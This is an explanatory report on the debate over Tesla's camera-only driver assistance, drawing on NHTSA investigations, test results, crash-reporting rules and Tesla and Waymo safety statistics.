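A car's radar doesn't necessarily act as a backup for its cameras. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in tests of five designs that combine cameras with radar, disturbing the camera images badly damaged performance, while disturbing the radar data usually mattered less. The researchers attribute this partly to designs that rely mainly on the camera. Radar may detect many of the objects that the camera misses, but the car benefits only if its software acts on those detections. Keeping a separate emergency-braking system that uses radar is one way to ensure this, though it causes more false alarms.

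A camera-only system with good software can also outperform a system with more sensors and worse software. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark or artificially lit road. The Subaru, which relies on a pair of forward-facing cameras, hit the dummy in 2% of trials. The Honda and the Mazda, which have both cameras and radar, hit it in 84% and 88% of trials respectively. Neither of them slowed down when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints.

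This shows that counting sensors is a poor way to judge a car's safety, but not that radar is useless, because the cars differed in much more than their sensors. Tests by AAA, a US motoring organisation, also found that high-visibility clothing sometimes helped at night and sometimes prevented detection completely, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. In the same tests, cars avoided the pedestrian 60% of the time in 2025, up from zero in 2019.

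None of these experiments compares Tesla's current software with the same software plus a modern radar, a test that only Tesla could run. The published results are good evidence that lidar and radar provide useful information that cameras lose in bad weather, but weak evidence of how much Tesla's cars would gain from it.

### The Model Y's 2026 test results

On 7 May 2026 NHTSA announced that the camera-only Model Y was the first car to pass its new driver-assistance tests. The result covers 2026 cars built on or after 12 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. These cars passed new tests of pedestrian emergency braking, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. They also met the four original criteria, which cover the technologies that lost their NHTSA check marks in 2021.

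The Model Y passed without radar. This is evidence for Tesla's side, because it suggests that a car doesn't need radar to brake reliably for pedestrians under test conditions. The rules also check for needless braking, so a car can't pass simply by braking at everything.

The rules for ordinary emergency braking are demanding in some ways. Under NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), a car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. The tests cover 19 required conditions when the car must brake by itself and 17 when it must add force to the driver's braking, at speeds of up to 62 mph. The car fails if it touches the dummy even once. NHTSA's announcement about the Model Y doesn't make clear whether the car met the original criteria under these tougher rules or the older ones.

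However, each condition gets only one trial. A car with an independent 2% chance of failing each of the 36 conditions would still have a 48% chance of passing them all. The tests can therefore identify a car that often fails to brake, but they can't distinguish a very reliable system from one that fails once in 50 attempts.

They also leave out many of the conditions that matter in the dispute over sensors. The braking tests vary the vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the lead vehicle brakes, but not the weather. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and at night, according to a summary by Humanetics, which makes crash-test equipment. Darkness is a serious challenge for cameras, but passing at night doesn't show that a car can cope with fog, dust or direct sun in the lens.

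The tests also don't examine FSD (Supervised). They cover basic functions that many other cars have, as Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* points out, and a pass doesn't change a car's five-star safety rating. Being first is also weak evidence of how Tesla compares with its rivals, because most carmakers had not yet submitted cars. NHTSA had postponed full use of the tests by a year, to the 2027 model year, after the industry's main lobbying group asked for more time.

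### What other companies use

Most companies working on self-driving cars initially took the expensive approach of using several kinds of sensor to reach full autonomy, planning to bring the cost down afterwards, according to *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision*. Waymo is now bringing the cost down. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. It still has six radars, so the total has fallen from 40 sensors to 23, a cut of about 42%.

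Waymo removed many similar sensors but kept cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the car's surroundings with fewer units, and that lidar and radar provide backup when a camera's view is limited. The cameras also have cleaning systems to remove water and dirt. Losing a camera may leave less overlap than before, but if the cameras fog up, the car still has lidar and radar. Removing similar sensors is much less risky than removing an entire kind of sensor, at least if the remaining cameras cover the same area.

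The company has an obvious interest in defending its design, and its announcement contains no test results comparing the old and new sensors. But its engineers seem to value lidar and radar for more than driving in storms. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, considers them important to safety "under all conditions", even as the company experiments with newer AI models.

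Some carmakers have dropped lidar while others have added it. Volvo made lidar standard on its EX90 electric SUV, then dropped it for the 2026 model year, blaming problems with its supplier, Luminar. Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2. In China, Xpeng launched its P7+ in 2024 without lidar but kept radar. In BYD's 2025 range, the more expensive versions of its driver-assistance system had lidar, and the cheapest used cameras and radar. Cars without lidar may therefore still have radar, so a company that drops lidar is not necessarily following Tesla's camera-only approach.

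These decisions are only weak evidence about safety. A company may drop a sensor because a supplier is in trouble, or add one because customers like it. A robotaxi also needs more from its sensors than a car with an attentive driver.

The price of lidar is now a weaker reason to leave it out. Uber's chief executive put the price of a solid-state lidar, which has no spinning parts, at $500 in his exchange with Musk. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, had announced in late 2024 that its next model would cost less than $200. A $500 lidar that lasts 150,000 miles adds a third of a cent per mile. A robotaxi needs several, and the company still has to calibrate them and write software that uses them well, so the lidars themselves may now be the smaller share of the cost.

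## What have US safety investigators found about camera-only Teslas?

NHTSA has not determined whether removing radar made Teslas defective. It spent more than four years investigating sudden braking in cars from the period when Tesla dropped radar, then closed the case in June 2026 without a recall. A second investigation, which appears to be still open, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD (Supervised) was in use while conditions such as glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras. The alleged defect is that the software failed to detect how impaired the cameras were and warn the driver. Tesla introduced that warning software when it began removing radar, so the investigation is partly about how well a warning substitutes for a second sensor.

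### How a defect investigation works

NHTSA doesn't approve a carmaker's choice of sensors before the cars go on sale. Tesla therefore didn't have to convince anyone outside the company that its cars were as safe without radar, and the investigations began only after customers were driving them. According to NHTSA, US law requires manufacturers to report any safety defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation also looks for defects by reading owners' complaints, company reports and news stories. It considers how often a fault seems to occur and how much harm it could do. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

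Most cases start with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators send the manufacturer questions and study the answers. The case then ends in a recall, closes without one, or moves up to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes an engineering analysis as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall, but a manufacturer can recall its cars voluntarily at any time. The repair for a software fault may be an update that the car downloads.

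NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. Its preliminary evaluation of sudden braking in Teslas took 52 months, and the one on poor visibility took 17. Owners can drive a car for years before the agency decides whether it has a defect.

Investigators have to decide whether cars on the road have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, not whether radar would make them safer. A camera-only car could be somewhat more dangerous than the same car with radar and still have no defect in the legal sense. The evidence also comes mostly from reported incidents. A driver who hits a stopped car in fog can report the crash, but usually can't know whether radar would have prevented it.

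### Sudden braking

In February 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked for no apparent reason, which drivers call phantom braking. The agency had received 354 complaints in nine months, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). The case covered 695,000 cars by the time the agency closed it. About 25,900 of them, or one in 27, had at least one report, mostly in Tesla's own records. The investigators found no crashes.

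NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical episode. A car traveling at highway speed on cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance feature slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

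The agency concluded that the hazard was low, and a rough calculation mostly supports this. If a car loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds and the driver behind doesn't react, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres, then by another 7 metres every second after that. At 65 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 58 metres, while one following half a second behind has only 15. Phantom braking is therefore dangerous mainly when someone is following too closely or not paying attention. With no crashes among 25,900 cars, the chance that an affected car had a crash was probably below about one in 8,600, provided that crashes were at least as likely as harmless episodes to be reported to Tesla or NHTSA.

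The closing summary also contains the most direct link NHTSA has drawn between phantom braking and the removal of radar. The agency wrote that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, but it did not describe the behaviour or give any numbers. The timing is only a rough match, because complaints to NHTSA began rising in November 2021, about six months after Tesla announced the change. Publicity could explain some of the rise, since the agency noted that complaints coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation.

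Investigators could have made a much better comparison by looking at the number of reports per car for 2021 model year Teslas built with radar and those built without it. This would have worked only for the period before Tesla switched off the radar in older cars, and only if both groups were running similar software. In a follow-up letter, NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for each car's identification number and its software history from May 2021 to December 2023, which is much of the data needed, but the closing summary doesn't include this comparison.

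Tesla had blamed radar for needless braking. If its camera-only cars then started braking for shadows, removing radar replaced one source of false alarms with another, and the public record doesn't show which was worse. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in roughly the first half of 2026. Some drivers may have stopped complaining, but the fall is so large that the software probably improved a good deal. If so, Tesla was able to fix much of the problem without bringing radar back.

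However, software that brakes less readily for shadows may also brake less readily for real obstacles, and it is impossible to tell from complaints about phantom braking whether that happened. NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to take any action, and included its standard statement that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) reports that in each crash, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one of the crashes, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode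 now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes. Investigators are checking whether six more crashes belong in the case. FSD has a degradation detection system, software that should detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as that system's failure, when visibility is poor, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately", not as the absence of radar.

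NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the defect more broadly, as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". A car that detected fog, warned its driver and then drove into a stopped lorry might have had a defect under the 2024 wording, but might not under the 2026 wording if the warning came early enough. The narrower definition also makes it easier for Tesla to fix any defect with software alone, so if NHTSA orders a recall, Tesla may only have to send its cars a better warning system.

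A warning system matters more in a car without radar. When the cameras fail, the car has no other sensor to detect what is ahead at a distance, so the driver is the remaining safety layer. But a driver who has been relying on the software may be looking elsewhere. Glare and fog also affect human eyes, so they could impair the cameras and the driver at the same time. An early warning gives the driver time to look up and slow down, even if the view is poor.

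In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A driver travelling at 65 mph towards a stopped vehicle would need a warning at least 133 metres away, about 4.6 seconds before reaching it at that speed. This assumes that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, during which the car travels 73 metres. It also assumes that the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which brings it to a stop after another 60 metres.

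Tesla reported the Arizona death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, about seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The two were probably connected, because NHTSA's notice closing the preliminary evaluation refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, almost 21 months after that work began, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

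Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars at the time. That could mean preventing a crash or only warning the driver slightly earlier. The other six crashes would presumably have happened anyway. NHTSA is also concerned that the updated system still fails to detect glare and airborne material or to warn drivers properly.

It is hard to judge whether nine crashes in a fleet of 3.2 million cars is a low number without knowing how far those cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. Tesla also told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

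### Would radar have prevented them?

NHTSA has not said whether radar would have prevented these crashes. The best clue is that investigators found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar usually detects vehicles well in glare and fog. But the older radars that Tesla removed were much less useful for detecting stationary vehicles, and NHTSA hasn't disclosed whether the vehicles in these crashes were moving. Radar also has more trouble detecting pedestrians than cars, so it is less clear that it would have prevented the Arizona death.

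Radar could also have helped indirectly, by revealing that the cameras had a problem. A camera-only system has to determine from its own images whether they are good enough. This is difficult because a uniformly grey picture might show thick fog or an empty road under a grey sky. If a radar is tracking a car 60 metres ahead and the cameras show nothing there, the disagreement is a reason to slow down and alert the driver. Tesla used such disagreements to find errors while developing Tesla Vision, but a car without a working radar can't check for them on the road.

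NHTSA's vehicle research and test centre, which can assist with investigations, could recreate the nine crashes using a car fitted with both the old type of radar and a modern one, and record what each detected and when. This would provide a small but direct sample of what radar detects when cameras miss something. If a radar detected the obstacle in time in six of the nine cases, its true success rate in crashes like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Even the lower end would mean that radar could prevent a substantial share of them. The test would not show how often the same radar would cause unnecessary braking, so it couldn't settle whether Tesla should have kept radar.

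### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Several concern the decision to drop radar, even though the description of the alleged defect doesn't mention it.

The request in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had supplied earlier in the investigation. Investigators write that the document appears "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. They ask for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind it, and for an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

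The document's contents are not public. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title is weak evidence because the document could be one engineer's argument for bringing radar back, or a list of incidents that colleagues later explained another way. NHTSA's description is better evidence because its investigators have the document, and they connect it with the limitations of cameras in the conditions present in all nine crashes. But they haven't disclosed who wrote it, when, or whether Tesla's managers agreed with it.

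Most of what outsiders know about Tesla's evidence in this investigation comes from NHTSA's short summaries, because Tesla has repeatedly asked for confidentiality. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own cars, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. "Radar Saves Us" was probably among the marked material. A later response has no public version because Tesla asked for all of it to stay confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) seeks the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents.

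NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation it carried out in poor visibility before or after it moved to cameras alone in 2021, and for any comparisons of performance between versions or configurations. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. Tesla's response should show whether it compared the same software with and without radar in fog and, if so, what it found.

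Investigators are also examining a change to the warning itself. In 2024 Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over. Drivers who aren't looking at the screen most need a warning, and the chime matters most to them. Tesla may have had a reasonable motive, since people tend to ignore alarms that go off too often. But Tesla had already removed radar, and this change weakened a safety layer that cars without radar particularly depend on. The public record doesn't show whether Tesla changed the alert before or after it began improving degradation detection that June.

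An example with invented numbers shows why Tesla might have wanted an alert that goes off less often. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded during one minute of driving in every 1,000. A sensitive detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. A stricter detector catches 70% of the degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of clear ones.

| Per million minutes of driving | Sensitive detector | Stricter detector |
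|---|---|---|
| Minutes with badly degraded cameras | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct warnings | 950 | 700 |
| Missed | 50 | 300 |
| False warnings | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 91% | 59% |

With the sensitive detector, drivers would soon learn that most warnings are false. The stricter one would annoy them much less but miss six times as many dangerous minutes. Quieter alerts would also be less annoying, but drivers might miss the real ones. NHTSA asked for the figures needed to judge these choices, including the detector's correct and false warnings, its misses, the thresholds Tesla set, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training data.

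The agency is looking for a similar trade-off in FSD's driving. It asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections, and the needless braking they cause, in poor visibility. For each update, Tesla has to describe any resulting change in how often the system misses real objects. The phantom-braking investigation did not resolve this question. If Tesla reduced needless braking by making its cars slower to react in fog, the drop in complaints overstated the improvement.

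On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability for its cameras that it said eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. NHTSA wants to know which cars have it, how Tesla tested it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. Better processing might well recover a usable image from a camera facing the sun, but it is less likely to help in thick fog or dust, where much of the light from the obstacle never reaches the camera.

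Drivers have to supervise FSD, so NHTSA asked Tesla about 15 public statements that might affect how closely people watch the road. Tesla had posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk had written that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post containing a video report that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Investigators asked whether Tesla considers each statement accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

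A year earlier, the agency had raised a related concern about a feature for drivers flagged as possibly drowsy. Topka (2025), who directs the Office of Defects Investigation, wrote in an email to Tesla that the feature might encourage people to use FSD when they can't supervise it continuously. A tired driver may well be safer with FSD than without it, but if the cameras fail in fog, a driver already flagged as drowsy has to take over.

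Tesla had until 12 August to answer all 24 requests. The day after the company asked for more time, the agency extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight included those about "Radar Saves Us", the 2021 validation and the changes to reduce false braking. Tesla still had to explain the softened alert by 12 August. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor any decision to close the case or seek a recall appears to be public. The 18-month target for the engineering analysis runs until September 2027.

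### Red lights and parking

NHTSA is also investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws. The case, PE25012, began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and four media reports that might be relevant. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists cars running red lights, entering lanes for oncoming traffic, and driving straight from lanes marked for turning.

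Radar would have done little about most of this, since it can't detect the colour of a traffic light or read a road sign. It might help a car that has entered the wrong lane detect an oncoming vehicle, but the original mistake would still come from the cameras or the software that interprets their images. The investigation may reveal a lot about FSD's safety, but it is poor evidence about the effect of removing radar.

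The closed investigation of Actually Smart Summon is more relevant, although the crashes were minor. This feature lets an owner use a phone app to make the car drive itself short distances, mainly in car parks. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 97 crashes and no injuries. Incidents of any kind occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions. The cars mostly hit parking gates, parked cars and short bollards, the kind of nearby obstacles that the ultrasonic sensors in Tesla's bumpers helped to detect. But the investigation covered cars from as far back as 2016, many of which had those sensors, and NHTSA didn't report separate crash numbers for cars without them.

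In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software failed to detect the blockage, and each car hit a parked car. The app's camera view showed the blockage, but neither user stopped the car. Both the software and the human safety layer failed, much as NHTSA suspects they did in the FSD crashes, but these collisions happened at lower speeds and caused only dents.

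Tesla released its first two updates to improve blockage detection on 15 January 2025, nine days after the investigation opened. It released two more that month to catch snow or condensation blockages that the system was missing, and a fifth to improve the response to moving gates. In November 2025, a sixth update added object detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026, citing the low number and severity of the incidents.

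The separate network provides some redundancy because it may detect a bollard that the main network misses. But the two networks probably make some of the same errors, as separately written programs do. If both depend on the same cameras, snow on the lens can also block the input to both at once.

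## Do crash statistics show which sensor design is safer?

Public crash figures don't show which sensor design is safer, because fleets differ in many ways besides their sensors. Tesla reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) travel about eight times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, but much of that gap comes from how Tesla makes the comparison. Waymo has better evidence that its multi-sensor robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, but that evidence doesn't show how much lidar and radar contribute. A comparison of similar Teslas with and without working radar would be far more informative.

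### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if a driver assistance or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver assistance such as FSD (Supervised), a company must report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving under at least some conditions.

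The current reporting thresholds come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. A tow-away now triggers a report only for automated driving systems, whereas it used to trigger one for cars with driver assistance as well. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's summary, incorrectly treats that rule as unchanged. NHTSA also no longer requires reports of some minor robotaxi crashes, such as those in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi and causes no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules. Counts of airbag crashes can be compared more reliably across the change.

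The order's biggest weakness is that companies don't have to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. Lambert (2026) calculates in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has filed about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla owners probably drive many more miles with driver assistance than other companies' customers do, so these figures don't show that Teslas crash more often.

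Tesla also learns about more of its crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some manufacturers receive crash data from the car almost immediately, while others may not learn of a crash until an owner contacts them. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 95 from its cars and the other hears of 20 from owners, the first will appear to have nearly five times as many crashes.

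Outsiders can learn little about what happened in a crash from Tesla's reports. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. According to Lambert, Tesla has withheld the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. He has been matching the remaining details, such as the city and time, to news stories about fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further matches in November. These show that a Tesla system was on at the time of the crash or shortly before it, not that it caused the death.

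The public files are especially unhelpful for studying radar. They give each car's model year, but Tesla built 2021 cars both with and without radar. A car's serial number would help to date its manufacture, but it is normally in the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, which NHTSA removes to protect privacy.

In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and explains that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. That approach is reasonable for finding defects, but it means the public must rely on companies' own calculations of how safe their cars are.

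### Tesla's figures

Tesla counts a "major collision" when an airbag or a similar single-use safety device deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact. In November 2025 it reported 715 such collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). With that many crashes, chance would typically move the rate by only about 7% in either direction. The dispute is about whether the crash rates Tesla compares are comparable.

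The table combines figures Tesla published in 2026, as reported by Electrek and in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million |
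| Manually driven Teslas without them | 855,000 |
| US average, as Tesla calculates it | 660,000 |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the US average, but only 2.4 times as safe as manual driving in a Tesla with active safety features.

Tesla compares its own major collisions with a US average drawn from federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It argues that these crashes are the closest match in severity, but many cars need towing after crashes that don't set off an airbag. The federal data also records airbag deployments, and Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, to compare Tesla's airbag crashes with airbag crashes nationally. On that basis, Tesla's claim at the time, which covered Autopilot as well as FSD, fell from ten times as safe to about three times.

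Applying the same correction to the newer figures would raise the US average from 660,000 to about 2.2 million miles per airbag crash, roughly the figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The match is approximate, partly because Tesla also counts devices other than airbags, but it suggests that nearly all of Tesla's remaining advantage is the difference between driving with and without FSD.

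Even the corrected US average includes much older vehicles. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to Reuters, and newer cars of most brands have features that prevent crashes. Tesla's separate US averages for highways and other roads are also only estimates. The federal data doesn't divide crashes the way Tesla does, so the company splits the national rate using the pattern among its own manually driven cars.

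Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. In its published methodology, however, the company acknowledges that the US average involves unavoidable assumptions, some of which may make the average too high or too low. For example, it notes that an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Missing crashes would make the average driver look safer and Tesla look worse by comparison. Tesla considers the comparison between its own cars with FSD on and off the "most direct and statistically valid" one.

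### FSD on and FSD off

Tesla is right that this is a better comparison, because both groups drive Teslas and the company records their crashes in the same way. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission supporting European approval of FSD, compares the two groups by road type using North American data from 2025. Compared with manually driven Teslas with active safety features, cars using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on busier urban streets and 40% fewer on local access roads.

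Separating highways from other roads matters because 63% of FSD miles in this data are on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If a mile on other roads is three times as dangerous, roughly the ratio in Tesla's November 2025 figures, this difference alone would make FSD look 17% safer in a combined total.

Drivers also choose when to turn FSD on. Suppose difficult miles, such as those in heavy traffic or rain, are five times as dangerous as easy ones, and make up 30% of manual driving but 10% of driving with FSD. FSD would then appear to prevent 36% of crashes even if it had no effect. A bias of that size would nearly explain the result on local roads, but would still leave a reduction of about half on arterial roads. Tesla acknowledges that it can't currently adjust its fleet-wide figures for weather, traffic or time of day, and that its results are associations and don't prove cause.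 It also limits the FSD group, but apparently not the manual group, to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer.

The five-second rule probably makes FSD look safer too. If a driver takes over from FSD and crashes ten seconds later, the crash is reportable to NHTSA, which uses a 30-second window, but Tesla doesn't count it against FSD. Some of these crashes have nothing to do with the software, so the longer window isn't necessarily fairer. Tesla could easily publish the results for both.

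Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, raised many of these objections in November 2025. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Lost reports make Teslas look safer than other cars, but they should matter less in comparisons between Teslas. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. The later results by road type make a safety benefit from FSD somewhat more likely, but its size is still very uncertain.

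Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't show whether removing radar was a mistake. It compares people driving with FSD to people driving without it, and most of the cars in both groups probably rely on cameras alone. If losing radar made emergency braking worse, crashes could increase in both groups, and the comparison might not reveal it.

The figures may also change as people use FSD differently. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The article counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. The count doesn't show that FSD became less safe, because it includes Autopilot crashes and the miles driven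 may have risen as fast. The share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If those miles are three times as dangerous as highway miles, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% without any change in how well FSD drives.

US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the critics' concerns in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They asked whether the agency has checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, whether it has examined the five-second window and the crashes that automatic reporting may miss, and why it lets Tesla withhold so much. They requested answers by 6 July, but NHTSA doesn't appear to have replied publicly. The senators also want companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road type and the methods behind their safety claims. That would make Tesla's figures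 much easier to check, though researchers studying radar would also need to know which sensors each car was using.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. In an earlier update covering 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) also reported 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. All these figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

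Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185. Chance variation in a count of 185 gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. That interval leaves out any error in the estimate for human drivers, which could easily matter more. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on fewer crashes.

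A paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* examines 11 types of crash over an earlier 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians, 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% at intersections.

Waymo's method is more careful than Tesla's. Waymo compares crashes of the same severity, uses human crash data from the places where its cars operate, and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods they drive through, according to Reuters. Its human benchmark covers only surface streets, not freeways. The company also works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals.

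Comparisons that match areas and roads may still not match trips. According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative has argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He has a good point about minor crashes, since human drivers often don't report them and Waymo has to report most of its own. His argument is less persuasive for injuries, because the human benchmark would have to be more than five times the true rate to cancel out an 82% reduction.

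The data are also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, which amounts to only about three in 270 million miles. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities, but only weak evidence on how they would perform in a blizzard or on a rural road.

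### Why comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't settle it

A careless comparison would favour cameras. Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes means that its cars go about 5.6 times as far between them as human drivers, while Tesla's published figures put FSD at eight times. After Benedetti's correction, FSD would be at about 2.4 times and Waymo would be ahead. Neither ranking says much about sensors, because the two fleets differ in so many other ways:

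| | Waymo | Tesla with FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Nobody in the car has to watch the road | A driver must watch and take over |
| Remote help | Staff can advise the car | None for an owner's car |
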